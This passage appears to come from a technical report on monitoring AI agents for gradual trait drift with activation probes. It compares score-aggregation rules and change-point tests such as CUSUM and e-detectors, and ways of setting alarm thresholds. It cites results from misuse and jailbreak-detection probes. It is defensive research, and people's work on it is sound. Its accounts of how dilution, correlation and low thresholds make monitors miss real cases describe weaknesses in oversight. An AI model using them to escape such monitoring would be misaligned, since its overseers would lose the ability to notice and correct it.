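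The EMA's starting value also matters. If raw scores have a healthy mean of 1.2 and λ = 0.05, an EMA that starts at zero reaches only 0.06 after the first step and takes 45 steps to come within 10% of the mean. On the Assistant Axis, where low scores indicate drift, every healthy run would appear to be drifting at first. Standardised scores avoid this problem because their healthy mean is zero.

### Dilution, over-triggering and time scales

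Averaging can hide a short event, an effect called dilution. Suppose 50 tokens in a 5,000-token step score three standard deviations above normal. They raise the step's mean by 50 × 3 / 5,000 = 0.03 token-level standard deviations. If the token scores are independent, that is about two standard deviations of the mean. If adjacent scores have a correlation of 0.9, it is only about half a standard deviation of the mean, too small for an alarm to distinguish from noise.

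Taking the maximum avoids dilution but causes over-triggering (alarms on harmless text), because the highest score tends to rise by chance as the text gets longer. With independent, bell-shaped noise, the typical maximum is about 2.5 standard deviations above normal among 100 tokens, 3.6 among 5,000 and 5.0 among 2.5 million. A healthy 5,000-token step would contain about seven tokens more than three standard deviations above normal, so one such token is not evidence of drift. A threshold suited to short texts will be too low for long ones.

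A window works best when it is about as long as the event it should detect. A shorter window misses some of the affected tokens, and a longer one adds noise from unaffected tokens. The table shows how far two events move a rolling mean, in standard deviations of that mean, assuming independent token scores. The burst is the same 50 tokens at three standard deviations of a single token's score, and the lasting shift raises every token's score by a tenth of a standard deviation.

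| Window | Burst | Lasting shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 50 tokens | 21 | 0.7 |
| 5,000 tokens | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| 50,000 tokens | 0.7 | 22 |

Drift is by definition lasting, so a drift alarm needs the slow series. The same time scale can't also serve to catch brief outbursts, so an operator who wants to detect those too can keep a fast series of token scores with its own alarm.

### Experiments on aggregation rules

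Researchers have compared these rules mainly on texts where a few tokens carry the signal. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which detects invented facts in answers, found that the maximum of each learned feature did better than the mean for all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The average gain was 1.5 to 2.1 points of AUC on four question-answering benchmarks. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and the maximum for social and governance content.

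Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published larger comparisons, all with probes for misuse. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes to recognise prompts that seek help with biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless. The mean probe and the EMA probe differed only in how they combined token scores after training. The EMA probe converted each token's score to a value between 0 and 1, smoothed these values with λ = 0.5, and took the maximum of the smoothed series.

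Cunningham and colleagues compared the probes with separate classifier models of several sizes, at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which uses about 0.6% as much compute as the main model. The EMA probe's performance fell between that of classifiers using 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. A third probe, which took its reading after an added question about whether the prompt was harmful, did about as well as the EMA probe.

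The value λ = 0.5 performed best in their preliminary tests, where the average was updated at every token. At that setting, the last three tokens receive 87.5% of the weight, so the average reflects roughly the latest phrase, which is too short a time scale for a drift monitor.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested how well probes trained on short prompts work on very long ones. The probes used Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted of coding requests surrounded by whole code repositories. The long attack prompts contained harmful requests placed before, after or among such repositories.

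Besides the mean and the EMA, they tested three more elaborate designs. An attention probe learns to compute token weights from the activations, then takes a weighted mean over all tokens. MultiMax has several scoring units, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. The rolling-mean probe computes attention-weighted means over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

| Aggregation rule | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed long attacks | Missed short attacks | False alarms, harmless security conversations |
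|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5% | 99.13% | 13.69% | 8.20% |
| EMA, then maximum | 13.55% | 1.73% | 11.37% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.88% | 9.98% | 3.28% |
| MultiMax | 7.76% | 0.4% | 15.31% | 3.28% |
| Maximum of 10-token rolling means | 1.23% | 3.03% | 8.58% | 11.48% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% | 9.40% | 4.92% |

The mean probe performed nearly as well as the EMA probe on short attacks but missed almost every long one, because averaging over so many tokens diluted the high scores. The EMA probe caught the long attacks but raised many false alarms. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raised no false alarms and missed 87.88% of attacks, which contradicts their statement that it over-triggers on long contexts. The attention probe's formula makes dilution likely because it gives every token some positive weight. Among 900,000 tokens,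 one token needs about 900,000 times the typical weight to account for half of the average.

Short windows mostly avoided both problems. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked as well but took 22 times as much compute. Rules based on a maximum could be fragile. A 20-head version of MultiMax gave false alarms on 82.14% of the long harmless prompts.

The rows do not compare methods at equal false-alarm rates. Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold on separate prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, and a different threshold would change both kinds of error. Their EMA formula also averages raw scores, whereas the Anthropic probe first limited each score to between 0 and 1. One extreme token can therefore move their average much further, which may explain some of the false alarms. Raw trait scores are also unbounded.

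Smoothing during training can help as well. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to give a verdict at every token of a conversation, including the model's response. Their labels applied only to whole conversations, so a harmless opening carried the label "harmful" if the conversation later turned dangerous. They made two changes to training. First, they averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one stray token couldn't make a harmless text look harmful. Second, they weighted the training error at each position by a softmax of the smoothed score z̄:

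weight at position t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / (sum of exp(z̄ / τ) over all positions)

With the temperature τ set to 1, positions with high scores dominate the training error, and the probe is barely penalized for rating a harmless opening as harmless. In live use, an exponential moving average (EMA) replaces the 16-token window because it is easier to compute.

They tested the probe on about 7,000 attempts to extract dangerous information, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. Each change alone reduced the number of successful attacks, and both together reduced it most, to about 1.4% of attempts. A trait direction made by subtracting two means has no training error to weight, so only the smoothing applies directly to it.

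All of these misuse probes are meant to detect a small harmful passage in mostly harmless text. Drift is more like a small change spread over most of the text, which none of the experiments tested. Means failed on long attacks and ten-token windows succeeded, but those results give no reason to choose windows over means within a step when monitoring for drift.

A high AUROC is also a poor guide to choosing a rule. The probe that reached 0.92 on planted instructions in Gao's test averaged activations over the whole request. At the threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, it raised no false alarms but caught only 4 of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. A probe on the request's last token caught 20 of the 38 at its own 10% threshold, but its false-alarm rate was nearly twice the intended one. An operator choosing between them needs to compare their detection rates at the same actual false-alarm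 rate.

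## Which statistical tests detect a lasting shift in the series?

Change-point tests turn step scores into an alarm. They differ in how they combine old and new scores and in how much the operator must know about the shift beforehand. CUSUM is the usual choice for a lasting shift of roughly known size. When neighbouring scores are correlated, it raises false alarms far more often than its textbook rates predict, because those rates are calculated for independent scores.

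As before, z_t is the standardised score of step t, with the sign reversed where drift lowers the score, as on the Assistant Axis, so that drift always raises z_t. A shift of δ means that the mean of z_t rises from 0 to δ and stays there. The calculations assume that the scores are normally distributed and, until the discussion of correlation, independent.

### Single-score limits and the EWMA chart

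The simplest test, the Shewhart chart, fires as soon as one score exceeds a limit c:

alarm when z_t > c

The operator needs to know only how healthy scores are distributed. With c = 3, a healthy score exceeds the limit with probability 0.00135, so the average run length (the mean number of steps before a false alarm) is 741 steps. After a shift of 0.5, the probability rises to 0.0062 and detection takes 161 steps on average. Raising c to 4.61 extends the average run length to about 500,000 steps, but detecting the same shift then takes about 51,000 steps, which is longer than most agent runs.

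The Shewhart chart suits large, sudden shifts. With c = 3, it detects a shift of 3 in two steps on average. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, that the chart gives the best chance of an alarm at the step where the change occurs. It detects small shifts poorly because it ignores all earlier scores.

The EWMA chart applies a limit to the exponentially weighted average E_t, in which the newest score has weight λ:

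alarm when E_t > L × √(λ/(2 − λ))

The square root is the standard deviation of the average in healthy runs, and L is the number of these standard deviations needed to trigger the alarm. The operator needs no model of the shifted scores, but choosing λ involves guessing the shift's size, because smaller values suit smaller shifts.

The chart can be slow if the average happens to be low when the shift begins. With λ = 0.05 and a limit of 0.42 (2.6 standard deviations), a shift of 0.5 carries the average from 0 to the limit in 36 steps, ignoring noise. If the average starts two standard deviations below zero, it takes 46 steps to reach the limit.

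### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids this problem by never going below zero. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k), starting from C_0 = 0, alarm when C_t ≥ h

The constant k is called the allowance. Subtracting it makes the sum tend to fall in a healthy run, where the average change is −k, and to rise after a shift larger than k. For example, with k = 0.25 the scores −0.4, 0.9, 0.1, 1.3 and 0.6 give sums of 0, 0.65, 0.50, 1.55 and 1.90. No single score is remarkable, but four of the five are positive and the sum grows.

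The best allowance for a shift of δ is δ/2. This follows from the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the shifted distribution explains a score than the healthy one does. For bell-shaped scores it equals

ℓ_t = δz_t − δ²/2 = δ(z_t − δ/2)

CUSUM with k = δ/2 sums log-likelihood ratios divided by the constant δ. The operator must know the healthy distribution and choose a shift size δ worth detecting.

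CUSUM also detects slow drift, but it takes longer. Suppose the mean rises by 0.0005 standard deviations per step, the rate of the slow drift described earlier. With k = 0.25, the sum does not tend to rise for the first 500 steps. The excess over the allowance then builds up and, ignoring noise, reaches a threshold of 20.9 about 290 steps later. The alarm comes near step 790 of the drift, when the mean has risen by about 0.4 standard deviations.

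The sum can also be used to estimate when the shift began. The estimated start is the step after the sum last returned to zero before the alarm. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses this rule to locate the start of an attack inside a prompt. The rule works best for abrupt shifts. In the slow-drift example, the sum's last return to zero would probably come hundreds of steps after the drift began.

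### A worked example

Suppose the operator wants to detect a shift of 0.5 standard deviations and sets k = 0.25. David Siegmund's approximation, from his book *Sequential Analysis* (1985), gives the mean number of steps until an alarm:

mean steps ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), where b = h + 1.166

Here Δ is the mean of z_t − k, which is −0.25 in a healthy run and +0.25 after the shift. The 1.166 corrects for overshoot, since the sum moves in jumps and usually lands past the threshold. If Δ is zero, the formula becomes b².

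With h = 8.0, b is 9.166 and 2Δb is −4.583 in a healthy run. The average run length is

(e^4.583 − 4.583 − 1) / 0.125 = (97.8 − 5.6) / 0.125 ≈ 740 steps

After the shift, 2Δb is +4.583, and the delay is

(0.010 + 4.583 − 1) / 0.125 ≈ 29 steps

An average run length of 740 is far too short for runs of several thousand steps. With the threshold h raised to 20.9, the same formulas give about 495,000 steps between false alarms and a delay of 80 steps. This multiplies the average run length by about 670 but the delay by less than three, because the average run length grows exponentially with the threshold and the delay only linearly. These delays assume that the sum is at zero when the shift begins, which is the worst case for CUSUM.

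The next table gives the mean number of steps that three tests take to detect shifts of different sizes. All three have an average run length of about 740 steps.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Single score, c = 3 | CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8.0 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 336 | 84 | 124 |
| 0.5 | 161 | 29 | 35 |
| 1 | 44 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

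A wrong guess about the size of the shift delays detection only slightly here. Designing for a shift of 1 when the true shift is 0.5 adds six steps to the delay. The single-score limit is faster only for a shift of about 3, and a gradual change of character is unlikely to produce one that large.

### What the optimality theorems assume

Gary Lorden (1971) judged tests by their worst-case average delay, which is the average delay when the change comes at the least favourable moment and after the least favourable healthy scores. He showed that, among all tests with at least a given average run length, CUSUM achieves the smallest such delay in the limit where false alarms become very rare. George Moustakides (1986) proved that CUSUM achieves the smallest delay exactly, at every false-alarm rate. Xie and colleagues explain that the exact result applies to a slightly different version of CUSUM,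 which resets a negative sum to zero before adding the new term rather than after.

Both theorems assume that the scores are independent and follow one fixed distribution before the change and another after it. They also assume that the operator knows both distributions and accumulates their log-likelihood ratio. Trait scores from agents probably break all these conditions. Scores from neighbouring steps resemble each other, drift may be gradual, and nobody knows the distribution of scores from a drifted model. The theorems are a good reason to try CUSUM first, but they don't guarantee its performance on real runs.

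Lorden's work also gives a formula for the smallest achievable delay when false alarms are very rare:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per step after the change. For bell-shaped scores it is δ²/2, so doubling the shift gives four times as much evidence per step. For δ = 0.5, D is 0.125, and the formula gives delays of 53 steps at an average run length of 740 and 105 steps at 495,000. CUSUM's delays in the worked example are shorter, at 29 and 80 steps. This is possible because the formula holds only in the limit of very rare false alarms, so it is not a strict minimum at ordinary false-alarm rates.

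### Shiryaev–Roberts and shifts of unknown size

CUSUM in effect finds the single most likely starting time for the shift. The Shiryaev–Roberts test adds up the evidence for every possible starting time instead:

T_t = (1 + T_{t−1}) × e^(ℓ_t), starting from T_0 = 0, alarm when T_t ≥ A

The Shiryaev–Roberts test needs the same knowledge as CUSUM and suits the same shifts. Its detection delay comes within a constant of the best possible delay as false alarms become rare, when delay is averaged over the healthy scores before the change instead of measured for the worst ones.

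This test's threshold, A, is easy to set in practice. In a healthy run, the factor e^(ℓ_t) averages exactly 1, so the expected value of T rises by 1 at each step. The mean number of steps before a false alarm therefore equals the mean value of T when the alarm fires, which is at least A. A threshold of 500,000 guarantees an average of at least 500,000 steps before a false alarm, if the assumed distribution for healthy runs is correct.

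Both tests need a shift size. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test estimates it from the scores. For every earlier step j, it finds the shift that best explains the scores since then, and it keeps the strongest result:

G_t = max over j < t of (z_{j+1} + … + z_t)² / (2(t − j)), counting only positive sums

The statistic reaches 10 after 80 steps averaging 0.5, 20 steps averaging 1, or 5 steps averaging 2. One threshold can therefore detect both small, long-lasting shifts and large, recent ones. The operator needs to know only the healthy distribution. But the threshold must be higher than for a CUSUM on the same scale, because searching over many shift sizes and starting times turns up more chance patterns.

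GLR also needs more computation, since in general it has no simple recursion. For a run of 5,000 steps it evaluates about 12.5 million sums, which is little work for a modern computer. For 2.5 million token scores, it would evaluate about 3 trillion. Limiting the search to a recent window reduces the computation, but a window of 50 steps will usually miss a shift that takes 80 steps to become clear. Running a few CUSUMs in parallel with different allowances is simpler, but their thresholds must be high enough to keep the combined false-alarm rate acceptable.

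### E-detectors

The tests so far achieve the promised false-alarm rate only for a specific healthy distribution. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends the guarantee to a class of healthy distributions, such as all those whose mean stays below some level. An e-detector is a non-negative running statistic M whose expected value when monitoring stops is at most the expected number of steps taken, as long as nothing has changed. This bound must hold for any stopping rule. If the alarm fires when M reaches 1/α, the average run length is at least 1/α, by the same argument as for Shiryaev–Roberts.

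The usual construction starts from a multiplier L_t that is never negative and whose average, given everything seen so far, is at most 1 under every healthy distribution. For a score x_t between 0 and 1 and a healthy mean of at most μ₀, one such multiplier is

L_t = 1 + λ(x_t − μ₀), with λ between 0 and 1

Shin and colleagues put it into the two familiar recursions:

e-SR: M_t = L_t × (M_{t−1} + 1)

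e-CUSUM: M_t = L_t × max(M_{t−1}, 1)

e-SR is preferable to e-CUSUM when both use the threshold 1/α, because its statistic is always at least as large, so it fires at least as early with the same guarantee on false alarms. The operator can average several e-detectors with different settings to cover shifts of unknown size, and the average is itself an e-detector.

One example applied the method to the points difference in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. The test treated an average of −1 or less as the healthy state, assumed that no game had a difference above 80, and was set to allow at least 1,000 games between false alarms on average. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned. The method needed no model of the distribution of points differences and no past data for simulating a threshold.

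Thresholds chosen to guarantee a given average run length tend to be higher than necessary. In the worked example, CUSUM with h = 20.9 has an average run length of 495,000 steps, but the general bound guarantees only about 34,500. To guarantee 500,000 steps, the operator would have to raise h to 26.2, which lengthens the delay from 80 steps to about 102.

The guarantee allows dependent scores, but the expected value of each score, given the scores before it, must stay within the healthy limit. Correlated trait scores can violate this condition. If the overall mean is 0 and adjacent scores have a correlation of 0.5, a healthy score of 2 is followed by an expected score of 1. Raising the healthy limit enough to allow for this would make the test insensitive to a shift of 0.5. These multipliers also require trait scores to have an upper or lower bound, or some limit on how often extreme values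 occur.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and belong to the same class. A monitor like this might not need a baseline from other runs, but it would still miss drift that was present from the first step.

### Correlated scores

Correlation causes more false alarms because high scores in a healthy run come in clusters, and a cluster raises the sum just as a real shift does. In the first-order process described earlier, a correlation of ρ between adjacent scores multiplies the variance of a long sum by V = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 3 for ρ = 0.5.

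A diffusion approximation, which treats the sum as a continuous random motion with this larger variance, changes Siegmund's formula to

mean steps ≈ (V / 2Δ²) × (e^(−2Δb/V) + 2Δb/V − 1)

With k = 0.25 and h = 20.9, a moderate correlation reduces the average run length from 495,000 steps to between 670 and 980, depending on the correction for overshoot. This makes false alarms at least 500 times as frequent. The formula that assumes independence predicts a false alarm in about one in a hundred healthy 5,000-step runs, but a monitor that restarts after each alarm would raise several per run.

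Raising h to about 58 restores an average run length of 500,000 but increases the delay to about 215 steps. The delay is longer because correlated steps each add less new evidence.

One remedy is batching, or averaging several steps into one score before applying the test. With ρ = 0.5, averages of ten steps have a standard deviation of 0.51 and a correlation of only 0.08 between neighbours. If the threshold for a CUSUM on the batches is set to give an average of 500,000 steps before a false alarm, assuming independence, even this small correlation reduces the average to about 150,000. Once the threshold allows for the remaining correlation, the detection delay is again about 215 steps. Batching makes the formulas more reliable but doesn't recover the lost information.

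The operator can also model the correlation. Xie and colleagues describe a CUSUM that replaces each log-likelihood ratio with a conditional one, which compares how well the two hypotheses predict the new score from the earlier scores. Under certain conditions, this version is optimal in the limit of rare false alarms. For the simple process here, this means testing the prediction errors z_t − ρz_{t−1}. After the first shifted step, a shift of 0.5 moves these errors by 0.25, or 0.29 of their own standard deviation, and the delay is again about 215 steps. This method requires the right model, and the true pattern of correlation in trait scores is unknown.

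An operator can set the threshold without a formula by replaying recorded healthy runs through the test, counting the alarms at each threshold, and picking one that gives few enough. If the recordings resemble the runs to be monitored, they will contain the same kinds of correlation, extreme values and task changes. However, measuring the rate of rare false alarms takes a lot of data. If the average run length were 500,000 steps between false alarms, a hundred runs of 5,000 steps would contain only one false alarm on average.

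Lasting differences between healthy runs are harder to handle, because batching doesn't remove them and a model of step-to-step correlation doesn't describe them. In the earlier example, run averages varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, half the standard deviation within a run. About 31% of healthy runs would then lie more than 0.25 within-run standard deviations above the baseline, and in those runs the sum would tend to rise from the start. With h = 20.9, a run exactly 0.25 above the baseline would raise a false alarm after about 490 steps on average, and a run further above would do so sooner. A larger allowance prevents these false alarms but makes small shifts harder to detect. Taking the baseline from the run's own opening steps also prevents them, but may count early drift as normal.

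### Uses on language models

The following applications of CUSUM to language models cover signals within a single answer, prompt or short conversation, not trait scores over an agent run.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* used 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the invented passages. Of these answers, 943 contained at least one such passage. Each token had 33 features, including text statistics and the probabilities the model assigned to its words, but no activations. The paper set every detector's threshold to give an average of 100 correct tokens between false alarms. The answers averaged about 120 tokens, so this setting allows more than one false alarm per correct answer.

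| Detector | Mean delay among onsets caught, in tokens | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, output compared with a limit | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

A recurrent network carries information forward from token to token, so the paper treats both versions as a learned form of CUSUM. A conventional CUSUM, which assumed that the features were independent and normally distributed, had a delay of about 41 tokens. Every detector in the table missed at least 60% of onsets, and the version with the shortest delay missed 76%. The average delay is 56 to 66 tokens if each missed onset is counted as a delay lasting until the end of the answer. Invented passages averaged about 11 tokens, so even successful alarms often came after the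 passage had ended.

Most of the improvement over the linear classifier came from a better score for each token. Decision trees reduced the delay by 12.9 tokens, and accumulating their scores with CUSUM reduced it by another 4.5. This suggests that a better trait direction may help a drift alarm more than a more elaborate test. But accumulation should matter more for drift than it did here, because drift lasts much longer than 11 tokens.

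The recurrent network's scores had a correlation of 0.94 between adjacent tokens. The standard correction for correlation predicted a detection delay of 126 tokens, but the observed delay was about 11. The correction assumes that detection takes much longer than the correlation lasts, and here the correlation lasted about 22 tokens, longer than the delay itself. The correction suits the worked example better, because correlation there fades within a few steps and detection takes dozens.

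Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, come closer to trait projections. Their detector looks for conversations in which a user gradually leads a model towards a harmful answer. At each turn, it projects an activation from Qwen2.5-7B onto five directions related to refusal, adds 64 learned features, and computes a risk score r_t between 0 and 1. CUSUM then accumulates the log-odds of the risk:

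G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + ln(r_t / (1 − r_t)) − κ)

The constant κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. When the sum is high but below the threshold, a small network simulates several harmful and harmless continuations. The alarm fires early if these continuations lead to very different sums.

On the main benchmark, the detector gave false alarms in 7.9% of harmless conversations and missed 11.3% of attacks. On two other benchmarks, it gave false alarms in 6.6% and 8.0% of harmless conversations and missed 8.2% and 10.3% of attacks. Alarms came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied. Without CUSUM, false alarms on the main benchmark rose to 13.8%, but the detector missed fewer attacks (6.2%) and gave earlier alarms, on average 1.49 turns before compliance. Yan and colleagues conclude that CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms, but a higher threshold without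 CUSUM would also have reduced them, and the comparison doesn't hold the false-alarm rate equal.

These conversations averaged about five turns, so a false-alarm rate of 7.9% means roughly one false alarm every 60 harmless turns. This κ is also unsuitable for long runs because it equals the healthy average. The sum therefore does not tend to fall in a healthy conversation, and the average run length grows only with the square of the threshold. For independent standardised scores with k = 0, an average run length of 500,000 requires a threshold of about 706. Detecting a shift of 0.5 then takes about 1,400 steps, compared with 80 when k = 0.25.

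Alshaalan and Rodrigues also used k = 0, to detect nonsense-like or fluent strings that attackers append to a prompt. They accumulated the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, standardised by the median and typical deviation in the system prompt. On LLaMA-2-7B, with 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, CUSUM had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for a limit on the highest single-token entropy. Accumulation therefore helped considerably when the signal lasted for a whole passage. They chose the threshold to maximise F1, and their figures imply false alarms on about one harmless prompt in five. They do not claim that the test is optimal, because successive tokens are dependent and entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio.

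Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, tried to obtain a formal limit on false alarms. They monitored a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 100 school mathematics problems. At each token, a score a_t between 0 and 1 combined signs of repetition with sudden rises in uncertainty. The test multiplies the factors 1 + λ(a_t − μ₀) across tokens and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/δ. If the expected score in a healthy answer, given the text so far, never exceeds μ₀, the probability of a false alarm is at most δ, however long the answer is. For δ = 0.05, at most 5% of healthy answers would raise one.

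The detector that Ettifouri and colleagues ran adds up the logarithms of the multipliers and resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative, as CUSUM does. The resets remove the 5% guarantee, because each one gives the sum another chance to reach the threshold. By Shin and colleagues' result, a threshold of 1/δ would still guarantee an average of at least 20 tokens before a false alarm, again provided that the expected score stays at or below μ₀. That is of little use when answers average about 1,000 tokens. The condition may not hold either, because Ettifouri and colleagues set μ₀ to 0.41, the 90th percentile of scores in correct, completed answers, and the expected score can exceed this level at some points in a healthy answer.

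The detector raised false alarms on about 20% of healthy answers, four times the nominal rate. It missed 44% of the bad answers from the standard model and 54% of those from a version compressed to four bits. An earlier attempt with μ₀ = 0.15, below the healthy average of 0.23, fired on 93% to 95% of all answers because the sum tended to rise even when nothing was wrong. Ettifouri and colleagues say a firm guarantee would still need, among other things, separate data for calibration and testing.

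## Where should the threshold be set so that healthy runs rarely trigger it?

The threshold should let only a small, stated share of healthy runs trigger the alarm. An operator can set it by recording the highest value the detector reaches in each of many healthy runs and choosing a value near the top of that range. About 60 independent runs are enough to certify a 5% false-alarm rate per run, but a 0.1% rate takes about 3,000. A threshold certified this way can still miss most real cases, as happened in one part of Gao's audit of activation monitors.

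### Per-step and per-run rates

A false alarm costs the operator about the same whichever step sets it off, because someone has to interrupt the agent and read the log. A run of 5,000 steps gives the detector 5,000 chances to cause that cost. If each healthy step triggers the alarm with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

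With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, 99.3% of healthy 5,000-step runs would trigger the alarm (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.993). Keeping that figure to 1% requires a per-step rate of about one in 500,000.

Steps in the same run are not independent, and Gao gives bounds that hold for any kind of dependence:

p ≤ per-run rate ≤ min(1, np)

If a fraction p of healthy steps trigger the alarm, the fraction of healthy n-step runs with at least one false alarm is between p and np, capped at 100%. It equals p if every step triggers in the affected runs, and np if no run has more than one false alarm. For p = 0.1% and n = 5,000, the bounds are 0.1% and 100%, so the per-step rate barely constrains the per-run rate. A per-step rate of 0.01/5,000, or one in 500,000, guarantees that at most 1% of healthy runs trigger the alarm. But an operator would need millions of healthy steps to measure a rate that low,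 so it is easier to count the healthy runs that trigger.

### Average run length and guarantees for every moment

An average run length converts to a per-run rate if a false alarm is equally likely at every step. With an average of 500,000 steps before a false alarm, the probability of one within 5,000 steps is

1 − e^(−5,000/500,000) ≈ 1%

In a run of 50,000 steps, the same detector gives a false alarm with a probability of 9.5%.

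The conversion fails if false alarms come early. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that a detector can fire early in many runs and still have a long average run length if it fires late enough in the others. For example, if a detector fires at the first step in 10% of healthy runs and after about 555,600 steps on average in the rest, its average run length is about 500,000 steps, but more than 10% of runs have a false alarm. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) describes such alarms as front-loaded and adds limits on the probability of a false alarm by any fixed time. Trait scores could well produce this pattern if healthy runs differ in their average score.

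Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, for their own detectors, the probability of an alarm within m steps when nothing has changed is at most m divided by the guaranteed average run length. For 5,000 steps and a guaranteed average run length of 500,000 steps, that limit is 1%. This bound does not hold for every detector with the same average run length.

A stricter guarantee limits the probability that a healthy run ever triggers the alarm, however long it lasts. A detector with a finite average run length can't offer this, because it is certain to fire eventually. The stricter guarantee usually relies on Ville's inequality, which is also behind the 5% limit that Ettifouri and colleagues tried to obtain. Suppose a statistic starts at 1, is never negative and, in a healthy run, has an expected next value no higher than its current value, given everything so far. The inequality says that the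 probability of it ever reaching 1/α is at most α. A threshold of 100 therefore limits false alarms to at most 1% of healthy runs of any length, and setting it requires no calibration runs.

This guarantee requires a statistic that meets the condition exactly, which usually means knowing how healthy scores behave. It can also make detection slow, because such a statistic tends to shrink while the run is healthy and has to grow back after a change. In an example from Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, the delay grows in proportion to the number of healthy steps before the change. They reduce the delay by starting a new copy of the statistic at every step and adding up the copies, with weights that total at most 1. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time of the change. In a simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations and a 5% limit, this version was up to about 350 times faster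 than the original. Their proofs assume independent observations, so neither guarantee carries over directly to trait scores.

Most runs end after some thousands of steps, so operators rarely need a guarantee over unlimited time. A simpler target is the probability of a false alarm within a run of a given length. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) derives CUSUM thresholds for this target, and the change-detection package *gridcp* (2026) finds them by simulation, though its guarantee generally holds only up to the simulated length. For runs of unknown length, *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) proposes a CUSUM whose threshold rises with the logarithm of time.

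### Setting the threshold from healthy runs

Without a model of healthy trait scores, the operator has to rely on recorded runs. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, give a procedure that works for any detector, and Gao uses an equivalent one. Applied to a drift alarm, it has five steps:

1. Fix the trait direction, the choice of tokens, the baseline, the smoothing and the CUSUM allowance, using other data.
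2. Replay m healthy runs through the finished detector and record the highest value in each. This is the run's peak.
3. Sort the peaks from highest to lowest.
4. Choose a rank r, using the rule below.
5. In live use, fire when the detector's value exceeds the r-th highest peak.

The procedure uses peaks because a run triggers the alarm exactly when its peak exceeds the threshold. Each run contributes one number, so correlation between its steps doesn't invalidate the result. The runs used to set the threshold must be independent of one another and of the monitored runs, and must come from the same distribution as the monitored runs.

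The rule for r comes from asking how the threshold could turn out too low. Let α be the highest acceptable per-run rate, and let q be the level that exactly a share α of healthy runs would exceed. The r-th highest peak lies below q only if fewer than r of the m calibration runs happened to exceed q. The number that exceed q follows a binomial distribution, so

probability that the threshold is too low = P(Binomial(m, α) ≤ r − 1)

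The operator picks the largest r that keeps this probability within a chosen limit δ, usually 5%.

Suppose the five highest CUSUM peaks in 100 healthy runs are 22.4, 19.8, 18.6, 18.1 and 17.6, and the operator wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of healthy runs will trigger the alarm. Setting the threshold at the second-highest peak (r = 2) leaves a 3.7% chance that it is too low, which is within the 5% allowed. Using the third-highest peak (r = 3) raises that chance to 11.8%. The operator therefore sets the threshold at 19.8, which only one of the 100 calibration runs exceeds.

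### How many runs it takes

The highest peak is the most cautious threshold that the data can supply. It is too low only if all m runs fell below q, which has a probability of (1 − α)ᵐ. Requiring this to be at most δ gives the smallest usable number of runs:

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For 95% confidence, ln δ is −2.996. A 5% false alarm rate then requires 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4 runs, which rounds up to 59. A 1% rate requires 299 runs and a 0.1% rate requires 2,995, or roughly 3/α for a rate of α. With fewer runs, no finite threshold can guarantee the rate at this confidence, so the procedure of Sadhuka and colleagues returns an infinite threshold and the alarm never fires.

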